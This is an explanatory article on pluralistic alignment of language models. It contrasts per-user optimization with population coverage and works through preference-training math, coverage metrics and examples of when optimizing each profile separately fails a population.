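# Per-user optimization versus population coverage in pluralistic alignment

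## What is the difference between serving each user and serving a population?

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research that deals with people who disagree about what a good answer is. It usually concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some users want short answers and others want long ones, and on political or moral questions they may want different answers. A developer can respond with *per-user optimization*, choosing or training the model's behavior for each user, or each type of user, without regard to the rest. Or the developer can aim for *population coverage*, the degree to which a model, or a set of models, has suitable behavior for everyone in a stated population.

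A system that gives each user exactly what that user wants may still not cover the population, even though a population consists of users. Whether it does depends on how the developer learned what people want, which people the developer asked, and what "suitable" means when they disagree.

### How preference training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. From a very large collection of documents, it learns to assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by drawing one piece after another. This training alone does not make it an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B,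 which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those responses. But good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

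Preference training uses those comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a *reward model* to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give even odds. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses.

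A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint can end up with text that exploits its errors. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting point. For each prompt, training seeks the model π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of the model's responses. π_ref is the *reference model*, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The positive number λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. *Direct Preference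 Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses β for λ, while *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/β, so a large β in the latter's formulas means a weak penalty.

If training could reach any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve this formula for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) minus λ times the divergence of π from the proposed solution. Nothing in Z(x) depends on π, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero.

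The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with caveats. Bradley–Terry turns that split into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the reference model produced both styles equally often, λ = 1 would yield direct answers 60 percent of the time. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.1 would raise that to 98 percent, even though the annotators would still be split 60 to 40. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, observed similar narrowing in real models as they weakened the penalty.

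Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the trained model and the reference model. Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. This gives a loss function that applies directly to the comparisons, and training on it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

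To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank four to nine responses at a time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the researchers sent most comparisons to only one contractor, so the data seldom recorded a disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to these contractors, to the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they used. They also thought it impossible to fit one system to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could condition on their own preferences.

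### Describing what a user wants

Gârbacea takes the same complaint much further, arguing that training on pooled judgments serves an "average user" who may match no real person. Gârbacea proposes learning individual preferences instead and calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. That is easy to believe for tone, length and technical level. Gârbacea is more cautious about contested values, where personalization may trap people in filter bubbles or entrench their current opinions. Factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for all users under this proposal.

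To personalize a model, a developer needs a *preference profile*, a description of what one user or type of user wants. The most mathematical form is the weight vector. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) start with several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and represent a preference as non-negative weights that sum to one. The weighted sum of the rewards then replaces r in the objective above. Someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as harmlessness has the weights (0.75, 0.25). This is precise, but few people could write down their own weights, and Kim and colleagues concede that even if a user did, the resulting model might behave differently from what the user had in mind.

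A profile can also be a stated view. Dierking and colleagues instruct a model to put individual autonomy first, even where it would otherwise recommend something else. In their everyday example, a user mentions being vegan, and the model should from then on give them recipes without animal products.

Personas are richer, with a paragraph about a person's age, country, work and habits. The trouble is that they are easy to invent. In their October 2026 survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani warn that a plausible synthetic persona is no substitute for a sampled respondent, and that a thousand distinct personas do not show how common each kind of person is.

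A history of past choices is closer to evidence of what a user wants, since it records what they picked. But it covers only the options they were offered, and people sometimes click on things they don't endorse. Developers can convert one form of user information into another. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict whether a user will like a given item, using either the user's interaction history or a written profile extracted from it. A stronger "teacher" model supplies the training answers, so developers don't have to ask people, but those answers are guesses about the user.

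*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) includes a user study that bears on how much data about other people can help an assistant serve one person. Participants preferred a personalized assistant's responses to those of a non-personalized one in 62 percent of pairs, where indifference would produce 50 percent. The researchers concluded that learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which people differ, such as how much an assistant should do unasked, but cannot fully determine what a particular user prefers on each.

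### Three kinds of pluralism, and whose preferences count

Personalization is one of several responses to disagreement. The standard vocabulary comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defined three kinds of pluralistic model.

*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one response. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and a careless decision gives fringe positions equal standing with well-supported ones.

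Under *steerable pluralism*, a model's response faithfully reflects the value, viewpoint or group identity it is given. This kind of pluralism is the closest to per-user optimization, because the model can be given a user's profile. Developers must decide which attributes to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can lead to stereotyped responses.

A model has *distributional pluralism*, relative to a given population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. A social scientist would want this from a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it would be a strange thing to want from an encyclopedia. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should have information about a misconception that half of all people believe, but that nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues accept that matching a population's frequencies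 would also reproduce its harmful opinions, unless developers first restrict the answers to reasonable ones.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism must name both one of these kinds and a *human reference*, the people whose judgments determine whether the model has succeeded. The reference may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human reference grounded in data.

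A model can predict a population's combined answers correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second answer yes to a question. If a model predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second, its prediction for the whole population is 50 percent, which is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

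### One question, four systems

Wu and Bodhwani also give a hypothetical example in which a city's residents disagree about whether to expand its car-free streets. Half want to expand them broadly (answer A), 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions (B), and 20 percent want to keep current access (C). Suppose each resident asks a model the question once and hopes to get the answer they already hold. Four systems that each meet their own standard perfectly would treat these residents very differently.

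| System | A supporters who get A | B supporters who get B | C supporters who get C | All residents who get their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best answer (A) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Perfect personalization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overton answer | A, among three | B, among three | C, among three | 100%, never alone |
| Distributional answer | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |

If "best" means the most popular first choice, the single best answer is A, but preference training on pooled comparisons does not necessarily select it. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the reward function, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the supporters of A and of C all rank the compromise, B, second, and B's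 supporters split evenly over their second choice. A then ties with B and beats C by 65 to 35, for an average of 57.5 percent. B ties with A and beats C by 80 to 20, for an average of 65 percent. With a weak penalty, the trained model tells nearly everyone B, which 30 percent of people rank first and nobody ranks last. Either answer is defensible, but choosing between them means choosing a voting rule, and a developer who runs the standard procedure makes that choice even if nobody discusses it.

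Perfect personalization does best in the table. It also matches the population without being designed to, since the answers split 50, 30 and 20 percent if every resident asks once. In this ideal case, serving each user and serving the population coincide. However, perfect personalization requires a correct profile of every resident, and it gives residents no hint that their neighbors think differently. A supporter of C preparing to speak at a council meeting might be better off hearing the case for A.

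The Overton answer would suit that person. It presents all three positions to whoever asks, so every resident sees their own view alongside the other two. But it need not show that A has two and a half times the support of C, and it doesn't give a plain recommendation to users who want one.

A model can match a population perfectly and still give most of its users an answer they did not want. The distributional system draws A, B or C at random with the population's frequencies, regardless of who is asking. A researcher who queries it a thousand times gets results very close to the survey's. A randomly chosen resident who queries it once has a 38 percent chance (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) of getting his or her own answer, compared with 50 percent if the system always said A. A supporter of C gets C one time in five.

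The reverse inference also fails. Wu and Bodhwani hold that accuracy about individuals does not establish coverage of a population. Suppose the personalized system correctly identifies every supporter of A and B but mistakes every supporter of C for a supporter of B. It is right about 80 percent of residents, and on a test panel that happens to contain 80 percent A supporters, 15 percent B and 5 percent C, it is right 95 percent of the time. Yet no one in the city ever receives answer C. A system whose errors fell evenly on all three groups could also be right about 80 percent of residents while still giving all three answers. Only a set-level metric, a score computed on all of a system's behaviors together, would distinguish the two systems.

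## How is coverage of a population measured?

How developers measure coverage depends on how they describe users. If they represent users as weight vectors, each of the system's behaviors is a point whose coordinates are rewards; if they represent users as personas filling in a questionnaire, the coordinates are answers. Developers can also take frequencies from opinion surveys or lists of views from debates. Each description has its own set-level metrics, and a system can do well on one metric while failing people in a way that another would detect.

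### Trade-offs between objectives

Suppose a developer scores responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering the model with one weight vector gives a pair of average rewards, and a range of weight vectors gives a set of pairs. One pair dominates another if it is at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the attainable pairs that no other attainable pair dominates.

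*Hypervolume* measures how much of the reward space a set of pairs dominates. In the definition that Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, the developer first picks a reference point r that is no better than any of the pairs on either objective. Each pair a then spans a rectangle [r, a] with r and a at opposite corners, and

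HV(A; r) = area of the union of [r, a] over all a in A.

Overlapping area counts only once, so a new pair adds to the score only if it covers area the others do not. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

Hypervolume does not depend on which user gets which pair, so Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, add three metrics that do. They steer the model with each weight vector w on a grid and compute s(w), the rewards it earns weighted by that same w. The three metrics are the average of s(w), its minimum (the return at the worst-served weight vector) and the gap between its maximum and minimum.

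Take three users with weights (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), and let the reference point be (0, 0).

| System | Outputs, in the order of the users | Hypervolume | Average return | Worst return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steering | (4,1), (3,3), (1,4) | 11 | 3.47 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Collapse to one output | (3,3), (3,3), (3,3) | 9 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Extreme outputs swapped | (1,4), (3,3), (4,1) | 11 | 1.87 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

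The output (3,3) covers an area of 9, and the two extreme outputs each add 1, so the hypervolume is 11. With correct steering, the first user's return is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. If the two extreme users get each other's outputs, their returns each drop to 1.3, but the hypervolume stays at 11 because the set of outputs is the same.

The gap has the opposite weakness. It is smallest for the collapsed system, which ignores its users, so Lee and colleagues warn against reading it on its own. The worst return doesn't separate the first two systems either, because in both it belongs to the balanced user, who already gets the best output available. Subtracting each user's return from the best they could have had would show the difference. The two extreme users each lose 0.7 under collapse, while nobody loses anything under correct steering.

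These measures also rank methods differently in practice. When Lee and colleagues tested five methods on summarization, Panacea had the highest average return (0.670) but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest worst return and the widest gap. Rewards-in-Context had the narrowest gap, but its average return was about half of Panacea's.

Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If it were (1, 1) in the example, correct steering and collapse would both score 4, since the rectangles for (4,1) and (1,4) would have zero area. Lee and colleagues set theirs slightly below the lowest reward any compared method earned on each objective, so including one very bad method can change every other method's score.

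Averages of weighted returns can also miss useful outputs. Suppose the only attainable outputs are (4,1), (2,2) and (1,4). Neither of the others dominates (2,2), and someone who insists on at least 2 for each objective would want it. But for any weights that sum to 1, (2,2) has a weighted return of 2 and one of the other outputs has at least 2.5, so no weighted sum ever selects (2,2). Lu and colleagues show more generally that fixed weighted sums cannot reach the parts of a Pareto front that curve inward. Hypervolume does reflect the value of (2,2), rising from 7 to 8 when it joins the set.

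Some researchers also report *sparsity*, a measure of how far apart the points on a front are. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) treat sparsity as secondary because it doesn't measure how good the points are. In their tests on simulated control tasks, the method with the best average rank for sparsity was among the worst of six for hypervolume.

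### The shape of a simulated population

Rewards usually have two or three dimensions, but a questionnaire can have dozens. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a 44-item personality test as each of 1,144 personas. Each persona's answers form one point in a 44-dimensional space, and the answers of 2,058 real people form a second set of points for comparison.

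*Coverage*, in their sense, is the share of real people who have a persona nearby. Let x_j be the answers of person j, N the number of people, and r_k(x_j) the distance from that person to the k-th nearest other person. Then

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_j 1[distance from x_j to the nearest persona ≤ r_k(x_j)],

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The radius is short where people crowd together and long where they are rare, so an unusual person does not need as close a match.

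*Uniformity* is about how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy, and Xiao and colleagues use the Hopkins statistic for it. They draw m personas at random and m random positions from the region that contains the personas. If U is the total distance from the positions to their nearest personas, and W is the total distance from the drawn personas to their nearest fellow personas, then

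H = U / (U + W).

In a cloud without structure, U and W are about equal, so H is close to 0.5. In a clustered cloud, personas have close neighbors while random positions tend to fall in the empty space between clusters, so U is larger than W. If U is three times W, H is 0.75. Values of H near zero indicate a regular grid.

*Complexity* estimates how many independent directions the points vary in. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbors inside. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) recovers d from the distances r_1, …, r_k to a point's k nearest neighbors:

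LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{ℓ=1}^{k−1} log(r_ℓ / r_k) ]^(−1).

In high dimensions, most of these neighbors are nearly as far away as the k-th, so the logarithms are close to zero and their inverse is large.

Coverage alone is too easy to satisfy. Xiao and colleagues show that points along a single line can pass through enough human neighborhoods to score 0.89, and only their low dimension reveals the problem. A population can also form dense clusters scattered widely enough to reach most people, which the Hopkins statistic would detect. The other two metrics can also mislead without Coverage. The personas of MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had a Hopkins statistic of 0.50 and a dimension of 22.3, compared with 0.57 and 14.4 for real people. Those values suggest an even and very rich population, but its Coverage was 0.06, meaning that almost no real person had a persona nearby.

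All three numbers depend only on where the points in the cloud are, not on which persona each point represents, so they would stay the same if the conservative and liberal personas swapped answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore check separately whether personas assigned a high level of a trait score higher on it.

Free text has no fixed list of answers, so in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) use an embedding model to turn texts into points, placing texts of similar meaning close together. Coverage is the share of human texts that have a model text within a fixed radius. The in-boundary rate is the share of model texts that have a human text within that radius. In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope. Two mention lassoing cattle, one a swing and one a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, a swing and a lash. It covers three of the four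 human answers, and two of its three answers are in-boundary.

Either score should be judged against what a second sample of people achieves, not against a perfect 1. Yang and colleagues tested such a sample on this kind of task, and it covered only 89 percent of the first group's answers and stayed within that group's range 90 percent of the time. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, sampled with little randomness, covered 21 percent and stayed within the range 97 percent of the time. They were within the range more often than people were because they kept to its middle. More random sampling raised their coverage to 50 percent and lowered their in-boundary rate to 92 percent. The models' measured shortfall also depends on the radius. As Yang and colleagues widened it from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the distances between human neighbors, the models' coverage rose from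 about 21 to 60 percent of the second human sample's. The finding that the models fell short at every radius is more reliable than any one of these figures.

### Matching how often people give each answer

For questions with a fixed list of answers, a developer can compare frequencies directly. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, the *total variation distance* is

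TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

This is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions equal. Another common choice is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which uses the average distribution M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Both measures are zero when the distributions match. In Wu and Bodhwani's example from the previous section, a model swaps the answers of two groups. The total variation distance is then zero for the whole population but ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6 for each group.

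Scoring each group separately can also hide a model's failure to reproduce the differences between groups. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another say yes, a model that says yes half the time for both has a distance of only 0.1 in each country, but it shows no difference between them.

The distance can also be small when a model omits an answer. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a subgroup divides 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of the subgroup holds. A model that predicted 60, 30 and 10 would have the same distance and include all three answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence does distinguish the two models, with values of 0.040 for the first and 0.007 for the second (using natural logarithms), but 0.040 is still small on a scale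 that runs to 0.69. A separate check for answers with zero probability is needed to show the omission clearly.

A researcher can also estimate Q in different ways, by reading the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer, sampling many answers, or asking the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these methods measure different quantities. Earlier research summarized by Yang and colleagues found that models are generally better at stating a population's percentages than at reproducing them in sampled answers. For example, a model may correctly state that 30 percent of residents favor a policy but never favor the policy in its sampled answers.

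### Counting the views in a response

Overton coverage concerns what a single response contains. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, define it for a question x with a set W(x) of reasonable views as

Coverage(x) = (number of views in W(x) that the response represents) / (number of views in W(x)).

The OvertonScore is the average over all questions. It gives a rare view as much weight as a popular one, so the researchers also report a version that weights each view by the share of people who hold it. They found six views on gun control. A response that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61 percent) and a mixed position (held by 5 percent), would have a plain score of 0.33 and a weighted score of 0.66.

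The views came from 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, of which 15 were on political controversies and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote their own opinion, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented their perspective. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A response counted as representing a group's view if the group's average rating of it was at least 4.

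The scores, adjusted for differences between questions, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Covering one view per question would have scored 0.17. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. Even if a view counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the plain score would be only 0.69.

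Part of this shortfall may come from the scoring rule. The formal definition requires that a majority of a view's holders feel represented, but the survey averaged their ratings. If 60 percent of them rated a response 5 and the other 40 percent rated it 1, the average would be 3.4, and the view would count as missing even though most of its holders felt fully represented.

The finding that the models generally score low is more reliable than their ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the others. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and did best on the rest. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first overall.

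New surveys for every model would be expensive, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, but they replaced one model's ratings at a time with predictions and kept human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The human scores are close together, so small errors can reorder the models. The automated version may be good enough for rough screening, but it is weak evidence that one model is more pluralistic than another.

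The OvertonScore does not penalize a response for saying too much. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the score always improves as a response adds perspectives, although including one group's view may reduce another group's approval and long responses are harder to read. Wu and Bodhwani suggest reporting coverage alongside *validity*, the share of the views in a response that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a response presents ten, including those four, it has full coverage and a validity of 0.4. Neither number measures how much space each view gets. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) tries to address this by measuring both whether each topic appears in a model's output and how prominent it is.

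Coverage can also depend on what information the model has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduces a metric that breaks real online discussions into distinct claims and counts how many a model's response includes. Responses included fewer of these claims once a user had revealed a belief. A benchmark that gives the model no information about the user would therefore overstate the coverage that users of a personalized assistant get.

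### Why variety is not enough

Measuring how varied a model's answers are requires no human data, but it doesn't show whether those answers match the population's. Counting distinct words can overstate the variety of opinions, because three responses can have hardly a word in common and express the same opinion. Entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), grows as probability spreads over more answers, but it ignores which answer has which probability. In the example of the car-free streets, residents divide 50, 30 and 20 percent over answers A, B and C. A model that gives those answers 20, 30 and 50 percent of the time has the same entropy as the residents, but its total variation distance from them is 0.3.

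More variety is not always better, either. If nearly everyone in a population agrees, nearly all of a faithful model's responses should agree too. A model that presents all three street plans in the same words every time has complete Overton coverage but no variety across its responses. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a milder form of this. Models' answers to open-ended questions became more alike after alignment training, largely because each answer was longer and combined information that had previously been spread over several.

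### When the yardstick is wrong

Using hypervolume or the weighted returns means treating reward-model scores as accurate. Lee and colleagues say the classifier behind their humor score favors short, casual replies over long explanations, so a wide front between humor and helpfulness may partly reflect response length. They also asked one of their models which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The spread between these responses increases hypervolume whether or not anyone who cares about safety would want the refusal.

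Scoring the same responses again with reward models that were not used in training is a partial safeguard. When Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness, their own method stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, apparently because that method had learned the peculiarities of the original reward models. Agreement among reward models is still not evidence from users, since the models may share the same mistakes.

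Human data bring a different problem because sampling error makes small groups look badly served. Suppose exactly half of a group would say yes to a question, and a model says yes exactly half the time. Sampling error alone would produce an average total variation distance of about 0.01 in a survey of 1,000 group members and about 0.09 in a survey of 20. A developer who reports the worst-served of many groups will therefore tend to pick a small one, even if the model serves them all equally well.

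The Overton benchmark also relies on small groups to measure coverage. Its 1,208 participants each answered three questions, and about 60 people rated the responses to any one question. They formed an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. A typical group therefore had six to nine members, and one or two of them could decide whether a view counted as covered. Merging small groups, or pulling their estimates toward the overall average, reduces this noise but can also erase a minority view that really is different.

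## When does optimizing each profile separately fail the population?

Under ideal conditions, per-user optimization gives complete population coverage. Suppose a developer knows the exact preference profile of each of n users, can give each user a separate model that behaves in any way at all, and can rely on one user's answers having no effect on anyone else. If u_i(π_i) is the benefit that user i gets from model π_i, the total benefit is

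u₁(π₁) + u₂(π₂) + … + u_n(π_n).

Each model appears in only one term, so maximizing every term separately also maximizes the sum. It maximizes the benefit to the worst-served user too, because every user already gets as much as they can. This holds however much the users disagree, since one user can get the blunt answers they want while another gets gentle ones.

The two aims can therefore conflict only if one of the assumptions fails. For instance, if a user's answers affect other people, that user's model affects several terms of the sum, and the developer can no longer choose each model separately. The remaining assumptions concern what the developer can build and what it knows.

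### Fewer models than profiles

Kim and colleagues point out that training, storing and serving a separate fine-tuned model for every profile is expensive. Suppose a provider can afford only two models for a population of three groups, and has four candidates with the following benefits.

| Model | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (35%) | Group 3 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
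| P3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| M | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Per-user optimization would produce P1, P2 and P3, since each is the best model for one group. If the provider keeps P1 and P2, the best models for the two largest groups, the average benefit is 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, and the third group gets only 0.1. Offering P1 and M instead gives an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.915, and every group gets at least 0.8. A provider who optimized for each group and then kept two of the results would miss M, because it is not the best model for any group.

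A model's value also depends on which other models are offered. If the provider can keep only one model, M is the best choice, with an average of 0.555 against 0.46 for P1, but M is not in the best set of three. Adding P2 raises the average by 0.315 when only P1 is offered, but by only 0.035 when P1 and M are both offered. Scoring the candidates one at a time and keeping the top few is therefore unreliable.

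Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1990s with marketing in mind. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, in *Segmentation Problems*, considered a company that may make k decisions x₁, …, x_k and wants to maximize

Σ_i max_j f_i(x_j),

where f_i(x) is the value of decision x for customer i. Each customer counts only through the best of the k options. One of their examples is a mail-order firm that knows which items each customer likes. With a single catalog of fixed length, the firm simply prints the most popular items. With two catalogs the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves every case exactly unless P = NP. That is why research on language models, including the work of Kim and colleagues, looks for small sets that are provably close to the best.

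Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that choosing k decisions is equivalent to dividing the customers into k groups and finding the best single decision for each. In the example above, the best division puts groups 2 and 3 together, and M is the best model for that combined group. Optimizing each profile separately would have worked if the provider had started from the right two profiles, but identifying them requires looking at the whole population and all the candidate models. *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (2023) describes an algorithm that starts with services built around k selected users' preferences. In the example, starting this way would leave out M, and only later adjustment could find it.

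### Profiles that share training

A provider can also save resources by sharing training data and parameters among profiles. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, tested this with datasets in which each pair of responses has one label for each objective. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 54 percent of pairs.

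If a developer trains one model on a weighted sum of two DPO losses, conflicting labels for a pair of responses can cancel out. For such a pair, the combined loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the first response equals the weight on the objective that favors it. With equal weights, this probability is 50 percent, which leaves the relative odds of the two responses the same as in the reference model. This happens even if one response is far more helpful and only slightly less harmless, because the labels record which response is better but not by how much.

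Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size with 0, 30, 60 and 90 percent conflicting pairs. They then tested DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters according to the user's weights. Rewards fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, and at 90 percent the averaged models were hardly better than the model before preference training. Removing the conflicting pairs generally narrowed the range of trade-offs the models could offer. The researchers instead had the models write a third response that appeared better than both originals on both objectives, and trained on that. This raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0 points.

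### When no weights describe the user

Even with a separate model for every weight vector, some users may not get the output that suits them, because weighted sums never select some balanced outputs, such as (2,2) in the previous section. Suppose three outputs have helpfulness and safety rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is never selected, because its weighted score is always 0.4 and one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. Lu and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each weight vector corresponds to a family of parallel lines, and the best output is where the outermost of those lines touches the attainable set. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies below the line joining the other two outputs, so the outermost line never touches it.

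Choosing an extreme output over the balanced one does no harm if users value outputs as weighted sums. Someone with equal weights gets 0.5 from either extreme and only 0.4 from the balanced output. But suppose a user's benefit is the lower of the two rewards, because an unsafe answer is useless to them however helpful it is, and so is a safe but empty one. The extremes are then worth 0 and the balanced output 0.4. A developer who perfectly optimizes any weight vector for this user will therefore choose an output worth 0 to them.

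Randomizing can remove the problem. Choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by coin flip gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. If policies (rules for choosing responses) can be mixed freely, the set of attainable averages is convex, so its Pareto front cannot curve inward. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. With K objectives, any criterion that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same has an optimal policy that mixes at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

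That theorem applies the criterion to average rewards, but not every user cares about averages. An assistant that answers half of all medication questions recklessly and refuses the other half may have respectable average scores for helpfulness and safety. Yet none of its responses would benefit a user who needs each one to be both safe and helpful.

A model may also be unable to mix outputs, for example if a company requires its assistant to always give the same answer to the same question. Ordinary language models do randomize, and the KL penalty keeps some probability on the balanced output. If the reference model produces the three outputs equally often and the user's weights are equal, the optimal model produces the balanced output 16 percent of the time at λ = 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the time at λ = 0.02. But a real network may not reach this optimum. Lu and colleagues argue that the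 relation between a model's parameters and its rewards is far from convex, so training with fixed weights can miss trade-offs. They vary the weights during training instead.

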